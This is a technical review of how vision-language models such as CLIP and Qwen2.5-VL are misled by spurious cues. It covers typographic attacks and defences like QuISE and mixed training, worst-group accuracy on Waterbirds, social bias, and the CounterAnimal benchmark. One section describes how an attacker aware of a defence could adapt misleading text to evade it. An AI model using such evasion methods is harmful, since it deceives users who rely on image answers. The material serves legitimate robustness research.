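Training on object questions alone nearly eliminated the errors on attacked objects, but LLaVA lost more than two thirds of its reading accuracy. The six models that Waseda and colleagues tested lost between 4% and 72% of their original scores on clean text questions. Training on a mix of object and text questions protected the models almost as well and mostly preserved their reading accuracy. Asking a model to describe the picture before answering, as Cheng and colleagues had proposed, was a weaker compromise. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on attacked objects to 76.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean text questions to 71.4%.

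The language model seems to learn most of this skill. Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.5% on attacked objects when the researchers applied the mixed training only to its language model, but 62.3%, slightly worse than before, when they trained only its vision encoder. This may explain why concept localization helps chat models so little. It improved accuracy on RIO-Bench's attacked object questions by only 0.0 to 1.7 points in the seven chat models that Liu and colleagues tested, though they call these gains substantial in their abstract. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, rose from 70.1% to 71.7% with concept localization, while mixed training raised it to 98.7%.

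### A new shortcut?

These results suggest that the training may have replaced one shortcut with another. After training, most of the models did better on object questions when a misleading word was present than when it was absent. The attack word is always one of the four options and always wrong, so a model can learn to rule out whichever option is written in the picture. That would help most when the attack word is the most plausible wrong answer. After training on object questions only, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.4% on clean pictures and 99.7% on pictures with the attack words closest in meaning to the right answer.

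Cheng and colleagues' older test set shows a similar result. Its questions offer two options, so ruling out a wrong answer printed on the picture leaves the right one. Printing a wrong answer lowered the original Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 86.8% to 73.9%, but raised the accuracy of the model after mixed training from 94.5% to 98.0%.

Learning to reject the option that matches the printed word can't explain every gain, because the trained models also improved on open questions about objects, which have no options to reject. However, the scoring on those questions penalises answers that resemble the attack word. A better test, which RIO-Bench doesn't include, would print the correct name on the picture and check whether the model rejects it. Assuming that printed words are wrong would be worse than the original weakness in a pharmacy, where the label on a bottle usually names its contents.

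### Replacing the text in the picture

QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues propose, changes the picture rather than the model, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-4.1-mini. The chat model first lists the text it detects and picks out any that might affect its answer, while a text-recognition program locates the words. QuISE then makes two copies of the picture and replaces each suspicious piece of text with a word irrelevant to the question and the picture, using a different word in each copy. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture.

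The researchers chose to replace words after comparing ways of altering the attack text in 600 pictures. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised average accuracy from 57% to 65%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% the models scored without an attack.

Lu and colleagues measure the defence with two rates:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{right when clean, wrong when attacked, right after the defence}}{\text{right when clean, wrong when attacked}}$$

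$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{right when attacked, wrong after the defence}}{\text{right when attacked}}$$

Across four chat models and 8,558 attacked pictures per model, QuISE had a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%. Prompting the models to check the picture for suspicious text before answering had a recovery rate of only 19% to 29% and a harm rate of 2% to 13%. The hardest attacks, which used text tailored to each picture and made up more than half of the test, still often succeeded. On these, QuISE raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 22 points to 76.7% and InternVL3.5-8B's by 35 points to 39.2%.

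The harm rate counts only attacked pictures, so it does not measure the loss in ordinary reading ability. On 1,000 questions about text in clean photographs, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score when two answers had to agree. It would have kept only 40% with a single edited copy.

Suppose QuISE replaces "ibuprofen" on the medicine bottle with "theory" in one copy of the image and "method" in the other. If the model reads out whatever is on the label, the two answers differ, and QuISE keeps "ibuprofen". But if the model guesses "aspirin" both times because the tablets are white, the answers agree, and QuISE replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Such agreement is more likely when the list of options is short. Deleting the suspicious text protected the models slightly better than QuISE, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but preserved far less of their reading performance.

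### From printed to handwritten words

Most of these defences rely on computer-printed words for training or for finding text heads, because researchers can produce them in any number. The projection and PAINT both improved accuracy on photographs of real notes, although neither was trained on any. The SCAM dataset allows a closer comparison of handwritten and digital text, since Westerhoff and colleagues made a digital copy of every handwritten note. The table uses Lu and colleagues' results on both versions. "Errors removed" is the gain in accuracy divided by the error rate before the defence.

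| Defence and model | Digital: before / after (%) | Errors removed (%) | Handwritten: before / after (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix, OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 42.9 / 63.1 | 35 | 66.3 / 79.3 | 39 |
| Dyslexify, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 53.1 / 83.8 | 65 | 70.2 / 89.0 | 63 |
| QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2 / 99.2 | 93 | 89.7 / 98.6 | 87 |
| QuISE, InternVL3.5-8B | 67.6 / 96.0 | 88 | 78.7 / 95.6 | 80 |

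Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify gain fewer points on handwriting than on printed words, mainly because handwriting causes fewer errors. They remove about the same share of errors in both cases. QuISE does slightly worse on handwriting, perhaps because its text-recognition program finds printed words more easily. The mixed training on RIO-Bench has not been tested on handwriting, since all of that benchmark's misleading words are in computer fonts.

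### An attacker who knows the defence

No one has tested concept localization, QuISE or the training on RIO-Bench against an attacker who knows how the defence works and adapts the text to it. Their success rates come from attacks designed for undefended models.

An attacker could adapt to each method. QuISE keeps the original answer if it cannot locate the text, so an attacker could look for lettering that the chat model can read but the text-recognition program misses. Against concept localization, an attacker could try many words and styles and keep those that still work. Some words do still work, since the altered encoders chose the written word 7% to 13% of the time on the pictures with generated text. If a model has learned to reject any option it finds printed in the picture, an attacker could mislead it by printing the right answer.

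## How accurate is zero-shot CLIP on its worst groups?

On Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, zero-shot CLIP usually classifies 80% to 92% of pictures correctly on average, but fewer than half in its worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, its worst-group accuracy is mostly between 62% and 76%. The Waterbirds results depend heavily on how researchers word the labels. A small network trained on the same Waterbirds embeddings can classify more than 80% of pictures correctly in every group, so the embeddings contain more useful information than zero-shot classification uses.

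### How the average hides the failure

The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird class (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds are photographs of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds.

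Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, measured the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on all four groups.

| Class | On water (%) | On land (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbird | 90.5 | 99.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP's worst group is waterbirds on land, with 70.1% accuracy. Mismatched backgrounds lower accuracy for both kinds of bird, by 18 points for waterbirds on land and almost 9 points for landbirds on water. Researchers usually report an average that weights each group by its size in the training set. That average is about 96% here, and it would still be about 95% if CLIP had misclassified every waterbird on land.

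These accuracies are higher than most published ones, probably because Ranasinghe and colleagues used an unusual procedure. Their labels were the names of individual species instead of "waterbird" and "landbird". They also classified each part of the picture separately and ignored the parts that best matched the label "background", which removed some of the misleading scenery.

### Why the published figures differ

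The standard procedure compares a single embedding of the whole image with two labels. The table shows worst-group accuracies from three papers that used it: *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* by Zhang and Ré (2022), *FairerCLIP* by Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) and *SAGE* by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025).

| Dataset and encoder | Zhang and Ré (%) | Dehdashtian and colleagues (%) | Ye and colleagues (%) |
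|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 47.0 | not tested | 27.5 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 74.0 |

Accuracy depends on the encoder, but results for the same encoder also differ by up to 20 points. The wording of the labels is a likely reason. Ye and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds with different sentence templates, such as "a photo of a landbird". The model's worst-group accuracy was 27.5% with their standard template, 23.5% when they combined 80 templates, and 34.2% on average when they picked a template at random.

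SAGE chooses a prompt template for each image, picking the one that gives the largest gap between the cosine similarities of the two labels. This raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 to 46.0% but left ResNet-50 almost unchanged at 41.3%. A wide gap shows that the model is confident, but it may still be wrong. A template could also widen the gap by making CLIP more sensitive to the background.

The class names may also cause errors. Ranasinghe and colleagues used a species list that classes five kingfisher species as landbirds, although most people would associate a kingfisher with water. If CLIP calls one a waterbird, the cause may be the ordinary meaning of "waterbird" rather than the background.

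Zhang and Ré found that ViT-L/14 averaged 86.6% accuracy on Living-17 but scored 4.0% on its worst group. The groups in this dataset are kinds of animal within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". Naming the groups in the labels raised worst-group accuracy to 48.0%. These groups do not differ by a spurious cue, so very low worst-group accuracy is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

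### Two causes of a low score

Worst-group accuracy can also fall because a model generally prefers one label to the other. Suppose CLIP answers "waterbird" whenever the following sum is positive:

$$m + k\,b + c$$

Here $m$ is the evidence from the bird, $b$ is $+1$ on water and $-1$ on land, $k$ is the influence of the background, and $c$ is a general preference for "waterbird" over "landbird" that comes from the labels. In this example with invented numbers, $m$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, and $k$ is 0.5.

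With $c = 0$, the model gets 93% right on matching backgrounds and 69% on mismatched ones. With $c = -1$, it favours "landbird" and gets 99% of landbirds right on land and 93% on water, but only 69% of waterbirds on water and 31% on land. Worst-group accuracy drops from 69% to 31%, although the background's influence is unchanged. The average, weighted by group proportions in the training set, is about 92% in both cases.

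*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy for every group, so we can look for this effect in two real encoders.

| Group | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 93.4 | 99.3 |
| Landbird on water | 44.9 | 90.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 91.6 | 55.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 59.0 | 34.0 |

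ResNet-50 does well on both classes when the background matches and badly when it doesn't, consistent with a strong background shortcut. The ViT has a lower worst-group accuracy, but it also gets only 55.6% of waterbirds right on water, where the background should help. Much of its error therefore comes from a bias toward "landbird". Better labels or a different threshold could reduce that bias without changing the effect of the background.

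CelebA provides less evidence of a shortcut. Yang and colleagues left the dataset out of their experiments because CLIP was no less accurate on blond men, the group that supervised classifiers tend to get wrong. They concluded that CLIP had not learned the link between sex and hair colour. In Zhang and Ré's tests, worst-group accuracy was still 8 to 10 points below average accuracy. That gap could come from the wording of the labels, since there is no sharp boundary between "blond" and "dark" hair.

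### Comparison with supervised classifiers

The ordinary supervised classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues trained scored 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA. Zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy is lower on Waterbirds but much higher on CelebA. The supervised classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples from these datasets, in which waterbirds on land and blond men were rare. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on these datasets, so its errors must come from its web data or from the labels.

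Supervised classifiers do far better with training methods designed for the problem. Some of these methods need no group labels on the training images. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first got wrong. It reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Zhang and Ré list seven methods of this general kind, with worst-group accuracies between 79% and 90% on the two datasets.

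Other methods, such as Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, use group labels. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Yang and colleagues applied it to CLIP on Waterbirds, training only the final projection into the space shared by images and texts. Worst-group accuracy was 73.7% with ResNet-50 and 90.8% with the ViT, compared with 54.4% and 58.1% for ordinary classifier training of the same layer.

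Yang and colleagues also trained this layer with CLIP's own contrastive loss, using sentences made from the class names as captions. They used group labels only on a validation set, to decide when to stop training. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with ResNet-50 and 89.7% with the ViT. For the ViT, the gain on the worst group did not reduce average accuracy, which was 97.2%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary classifier training. Xue and colleagues' theory does not explain this result, because in their analysis contrastive training loses its advantage when captions contain only class labels. The text encoder may have helped by giving the model a better starting point than a new classifier has.

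Zhang and Ré compared several ways of classifying images from the same frozen CLIP embeddings. The linear classifier in the table is trained on the labelled images and doesn't use the text encoder. The adapter is a small two-layer network that transforms the image embedding before CLIP compares it with the labels. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 (%) | CelebA, ResNet-50 (%) | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 (%) | CelebA, ViT-L/14 (%) |
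|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 | 74.0 | 25.7 | 62.1 |
| Linear classifier | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 | 36.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

On CelebA, classifiers trained in the ordinary way on the skewed data did much worse than zero-shot classification with both encoders. Since the embeddings were the same, the trained classifiers must have picked up the shortcut from the benchmark's training set. On Waterbirds, the linear classifier did worse than zero-shot classification with ResNet-50 but much better with ViT-L/14. Zero-shot classification therefore avoids learning one shortcut from the benchmark's training data, but it also misses examples that could correct other errors.

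### What the frozen embedding already contains

Zhang and Ré noticed that when CLIP does badly on a group, its embeddings of that group tend to lie far from those of other images in the same class. An ordinary adapter moves each image towards the text embedding of its class, which does not always bring the groups together. A *contrastive adapter* also compares images with each other:

- The *anchor* is an image that zero-shot CLIP classifies wrongly, such as a waterbird on land.
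- The *positives* are images of the same class that CLIP classifies correctly, such as waterbirds on water.
- The *negatives* are the images of other classes whose embeddings are closest to the anchor, such as landbirds on land.

Let $f(u)$ be the adapter's output for the anchor, scaled to length 1, and $f(p)$ and $f(n)$ the outputs for a positive and a negative. With $P$ positives and a temperature $\tau$, the extra loss for one anchor is

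$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}}{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}+\sum_{n}e^{f(u)\cdot f(n)/\tau}}$$

The loss is low when the anchor is closer to the positives than to the negatives. The method also keeps the usual comparison with the class labels and trains the adapter on equal numbers of images that zero-shot CLIP got right and wrong. It uses CLIP's mistakes in place of group labels for the training images, but Zhang and Ré used group labels on a validation set to choose the settings.

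The adapter, which has at most about 1% as many parameters as a ResNet-50, receives only the frozen embedding, so it cannot add information about a picture that the embedding lacks. Because it classifies 86.9% of the worst group correctly on new images, the embedding must already contain the information needed to distinguish most waterbirds from landbirds, even on the wrong background. With only 100 training images, one of them from the smallest group, the adapter still beat zero-shot classification on Waterbirds by 20.8 points.

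A simple linear classifier can also use this information if its training data are balanced. With two labels, zero-shot CLIP chooses the first whenever

$$v\cdot(t_1 - t_2) > 0$$

where $v$ is the image embedding and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the label embeddings. Only the component of the image along one direction, $t_1 - t_2$, affects the answer. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports results for deep feature reweighting, a method that refits a linear layer on data with balanced groups. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on Waterbirds with a CLIP ViT and 80.4% with a ResNet. A better direction therefore exists, and the two class names do not find it.

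CLIP's embeddings can be put to better use without human labels. Dehdashtian and colleagues used CLIP's zero-shot predictions of the bird and the background to train new mappings for the image and text embeddings. These mappings preserve information about the class while reducing dependence on the background. They raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 78.1%. Other methods use a written description of the cue to remove the matching direction from the embedding.

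Changing the encoder is another option. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained a model called CLIPpy on 12 million image-text pairs. It has no class token, and each entry of its image embedding is the highest value that any patch produces for that entry. Its image encoder also starts from a network trained on images alone. CLIPpy scored at least 74.9% in every Waterbirds group, while an ordinary CLIP trained on similar data scored 38.8% in its worst group. Changing the background shifted CLIPpy's accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 32 for the ordinary CLIP. However, the researchers scored both models with their patch-by-patch procedure, which suits CLIPpy because it was designed to locate objects.

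### Babies and pacifiers

Waterbirds pictures are collages, and both benchmarks test a cue that researchers chose in advance. Yang and colleagues looked for unknown cues in ImageNet photographs. They used an object detector to list what else was visible in each picture, then compared CLIP's accuracy on a class with and without each object $s$:

$$\delta(s) = \text{accuracy with } s - \text{accuracy without } s$$

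The table shows the examples they reported for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| Class | Cue | Accuracy lost without the cue (points) | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | baby | 62.1 | water bottle |
| Can opener | can | 45.2 | letter opener |
| Eraser | hand | 18.5 | pencil case |
| Whistle | ring | 15.2 | padlock |
| Pencil sharpener | pencil | 8.4 | pencil case |

Learning from captions could plausibly produce these results, since a photograph of a baby with a pacifier is likely to have a caption that mentions both. But supervised classifiers have similar problems. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a supervised ResNet-50 recognised 55% of pictures of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, but only 24% of those in which the dog wore no collar.

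The differences may exaggerate the effect of the cue. The researchers ranked many combinations of class and object and reported prominent ones, which favours large differences. Pictures without the cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons, for example if the pacifier is smaller or surrounded by other objects. Someone also has to decide which cues are spurious. CLIP might recognise yellow taxis more easily than others, but yellow is arguably part of what a taxi looks like in some cities.

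The pacifier error was easy to correct once the researchers had found it. Training CLIP's projection on labelled pictures of pacifiers and water bottles raised accuracy on pacifiers without a baby from 30.8% to 96.2%. Ordinary classifier training worked as well as the researchers' own method, which pushes the cue and the class apart. But heat maps of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer showed that the ordinary classifier still focused on the baby's face, so accuracy can improve while a model continues to use the cue.

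### Do larger models and datasets help?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* tested its 194 models on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars is a set of collages, and the task is to distinguish city cars from country cars. Each collage has two spurious cues: a city or country background, and a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object give eight groups.

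Larger models were clearly more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between parameter count and accuracy. The correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group of UrbanCars.

The UrbanCars results were erratic. One SigLIP 2 model scored 82.4% on its worst group at the Base size, 34.4% at Large and 50.4% at a still larger size. Such jumps may be due partly to a changing bias toward one of the two labels, as with the ViT on Waterbirds, as well as to greater reliance on the background.

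The size of the training dataset was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. The researchers also credit careful data selection with an improvement of up to 25 points on UrbanCars, because models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% and those trained on the similarly large CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. But these models also differ in design, and filtering alone does not guarantee a robust model. Models trained on DFN-2B, another filtered dataset of about the same size, averaged 62.8%, hardly more than the 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

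### Faces and the label "criminal"

Some spurious associations involve people rather than backgrounds. A portrait contains no evidence that someone is a criminal, so a model that bases that label on race or sex is using a spurious cue. OpenAI's *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) tested for this by having CLIP classify 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, sex and age. The labels included crime-related and non-human categories.

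*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) adapted this test to study the effect of a larger dataset. It used portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions, the same grey T-shirt and a white background. The eight labels were "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". It compared three models with the same ViT-L/14 design but different training data.

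| Training data | "Human being", all faces (%) | "Criminal", Black men (%) | "Criminal", Black women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 |
| LAION-400M | 18.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| LAION-2B | 9.4 | 77.4 | 41.3 |

The model trained on LAION-2B labelled Black men as criminals more than five times as often as the one trained on the smaller LAION dataset. A hate-speech detector also flagged a larger share of captions in LAION-2B, 0.34% compared with 0.30%. But the datasets differed in more than size, because LAION's builders had also lowered the minimum CLIP score for including a pair from 0.30 to 0.28. The absolute rates also depend on the list of labels. Its only harmless description of a person was "a photo of a human being", which few captions use for a portrait.

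Other studies do not find that more data makes these associations worse. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) ranked FairFace images by how well they matched sentences such as "a photo of a criminal person" or "a photo of a friendly person". It measured *skew*, the natural logarithm of the most over-represented group's share of the top 1,000 images divided by its share of the whole collection. If the collection had equal numbers of men and women, a skew of 0.2 would mean that one sex made up about 61% of the top 1,000.

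The skew by sex was 0.29 for a model trained on 5.6 million examples, 0.21 to 0.26 for models trained on 15 million, and 0.19 to 0.23 for OpenAI's models, trained on 400 million. Berg and colleagues concluded that larger training sets reduce bias, but the datasets also came from different sources, and the ranges for the two larger ones overlap. Skew by race can be much higher. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured 0.77 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, meaning the most favoured group was about twice as common among the top results as expected.

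*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that SigLIP's associations between sex and occupation did not improve when the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples. The models also matched random ImageNet pictures with "male" more often than with "female", and the extra data did not change this.

The content of the dataset seems to matter more than its size. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of dataset best predicted social bias, while the design of the network made little difference. Datasets filtered to improve performance on standard tasks tended to produce more biased models, so filtering that raises accuracy on objects may also strengthen associations between people and stereotypes.

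*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) traces one such association to the captions. Almost all of the 59 crime-related words appeared more often in captions of images of men, and CLIP also matched them more closely with images of men. But the words most strongly linked to men in the captions were only slightly more likely to have a strong link in CLIP, so word counts explain only a small part of why the words differ in CLIP.

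## Does CLIP rely on backgrounds less than supervised classifiers do?

CLIP does better than supervised classifiers on backgrounds chosen to mislead an ImageNet classifier, but about as well or slightly worse on backgrounds chosen to mislead CLIP. Both kinds of model lose accuracy when animals appear in unusual surroundings. Some of this loss occurs because the photographs are harder in other ways, though researchers disagree about how much.

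### The case for CLIP

Variants of ImageNet keep its classes but replace its photographs, for example with sketches or with pictures of household objects in odd poses. Supervised classifiers lose much of their accuracy on these variants, but zero-shot CLIP loses far less.

A classifier that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the variants too, so a fair comparison has to allow for overall skill. When researchers plot the two accuracies for many supervised models, the points lie close to a line. *Effective robustness* is a model's height above that line:

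$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy on changed images} - \beta(a)$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary images, and $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy the line predicts on changed images. If supervised classifiers that score 75% on ordinary images typically score 50% on changed ones, a model that scores 75% and 60% has an effective robustness of 10 points.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributed this robustness to diverse training images, an explanation that Xue and colleagues disputed. If the explanation is right, CLIP's robustness should not extend to cues that are common in web images.

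Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, looked for effective robustness within ImageNet's own photographs. They used a supervised ResNet-50 whose internal features are unusually easy to interpret. For each of the 1,000 classes, human annotators examined the five features that mattered most to the classifier. They marked 630 of these 5,000 combinations as spurious, such as rippling water for "otter". The researchers then scored how strongly the spurious features of class $c$ appear in an image $x$:

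$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

$S_c$ is the set of spurious features for the class, and $r_i(x)$ is the output of feature $i$. Subtracting the class average $\mu_{ic}$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_{ic}$ puts all features on the same scale. An otter in open water gets a high score, and an otter on land gets a low one.

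For the 357 classes with spurious features, the researchers compared accuracy on the ten validation images that scored highest for those features and the ten that scored lowest. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 points. Zero-shot CLIP did better on the low-scoring images than the trend across models would predict from its accuracy on the high-scoring ones.

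The models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes. The correlation between two models' gaps across classes averaged 0.69, and the gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues concluded that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on its training method. Their study shows that different methods produce similar biases, but it does not test the effect of different data, because nearly all of the models were trained on ImageNet.

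In 15.7% of the classes, the cue lowered accuracy instead of raising it. Models were 54 points less accurate on pictures of car wheels that prominently showed the rest of the car, presumably because they predicted a type of car.

These results may favour CLIP, because the researchers found the cues using a classifier trained on ImageNet. A model trained on other data may not rely on the same cues.

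### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made the same objection to the ImageNet variants and based a test on CLIP's own mistakes. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. After removing unclear pictures, they labelled the backgrounds by hand, using categories such as snow, grass and water.

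A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M then classified the photographs, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The researchers kept only animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between the two groups. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

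The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. The easy backgrounds also tend to be more common on the web than the hard ones. The researchers searched LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-2B, for pictures of 44 of the animals and counted the backgrounds in the top 100 results. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44.

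The table shows results for some of the models. The supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
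| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy. Training on a dataset five times as large made little difference, but carefully filtered datasets such as DataComp-1B reduced the drop in accuracy considerably. However, some filters based on CLIP scores made encoders more susceptible to another shortcut, handwritten notes.

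The supervised ViT-B/16 lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models of the same design lost between 14.4 and 20.9, depending on their training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded that CLIP does not always generalise better than ImageNet classifiers.

### The same test built around an ImageNet classifier

The groups depend on where one CLIP model did badly, so the procedure favours models that make different mistakes. The model used for the selection lost 30.2 points, while three other ViT-B/32 models lost only 22 to 24. To see how much the choice of model matters, Wang, Lin and colleagues used a supervised ResNet-50 to select new easy and hard groups.

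On the new groups, the supervised classifiers lost more accuracy than on the original ones, while most CLIP models lost about the same. The average loss for the 14 supervised classifiers other than the ResNet-50 rose from 13.9 to 21.5 points. The average for 17 CLIP models was 15.0 points on the original groups and 15.1 on the new ones. The CLIP average excludes the ViT-B/32 models, which lost more on the groups chosen with a ViT-B/32.

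The CounterAnimal paper describes the dataset's cues as specific to CLIP. But the backgrounds that misled a ResNet-50 were just as harmful to most CLIP models. The supervised classifiers did well on the original CounterAnimal largely because its groups did not target their weaknesses.

The table pairs each CLIP model with the supervised classifier closest to it in accuracy on the easy photographs. Comparing the pair's accuracy on the hard photographs gives a rough measure of effective robustness. Each cell gives easy and hard accuracy in percent.

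| CLIP model | Groups chosen with CLIP: CLIP | Groups chosen with CLIP: supervised | Groups chosen with ResNet-50: CLIP | Groups chosen with ResNet-50: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 73.1 / 56.6 | 73.4 / 56.1 | 73.5 / 56.6 | 73.8 / 46.7 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 85.4 / 70.3 | 85.0 / 75.0 | 81.7 / 67.6 | 82.4 / 59.5 |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | 82.2 / 66.3 | 81.8 / 68.2 | 78.9 / 63.1 | 78.3 / 55.4 |
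| DataComp-1B ViT-L/14 | 89.3 / 79.9 | 89.1 / 81.5 | 88.9 / 77.1 | 88.9 / 73.9 |

On the groups chosen with CLIP, these CLIP models range from roughly matching the supervised classifier's hard accuracy to falling 5 points below it. On the groups chosen with the ResNet-50, they are ahead by 3 to 10 points. Together, the tests suggest a modest advantage for CLIP. But the supervised classifiers all trained on the same data as the ResNet-50, so they probably share its weaknesses more than CLIP models share one another's, which would exaggerate CLIP's advantage.

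The two selections also had the same easy background for eight of the nine animals whose backgrounds Wang, Lin and colleagues list. This fits the finding in *Spuriosity Rankings* that different models have similar gaps.

### How much of the gap comes from the background?

Photographs with different backgrounds can also differ in other ways. For example, a flamingo in the sky is flying, so its pose and outline differ from those of a flamingo standing in water. Chance also adds to the gap in measured accuracy between backgrounds. If a model's true accuracy were 70% on each of five backgrounds, with 150 photographs per background, its best and worst measured accuracies would still differ by about 9 points on average, which is more than the 5 points CounterAnimal required.

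In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the background would narrow the gap between easy and hard photographs. They used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each picture, replaced everything outside one chosen outline with grey, then cropped the picture to that object and enlarged it. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5 when they used the correct label to help choose the outline, and to 8.8 when they chose it without the label.

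Removing the background therefore closed a little over 40% of the gap. The background may account for less than that, because enlarging the animal could also have helped. The researchers also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the object's outline as extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but AlphaCLIP still receives the background and may use it.

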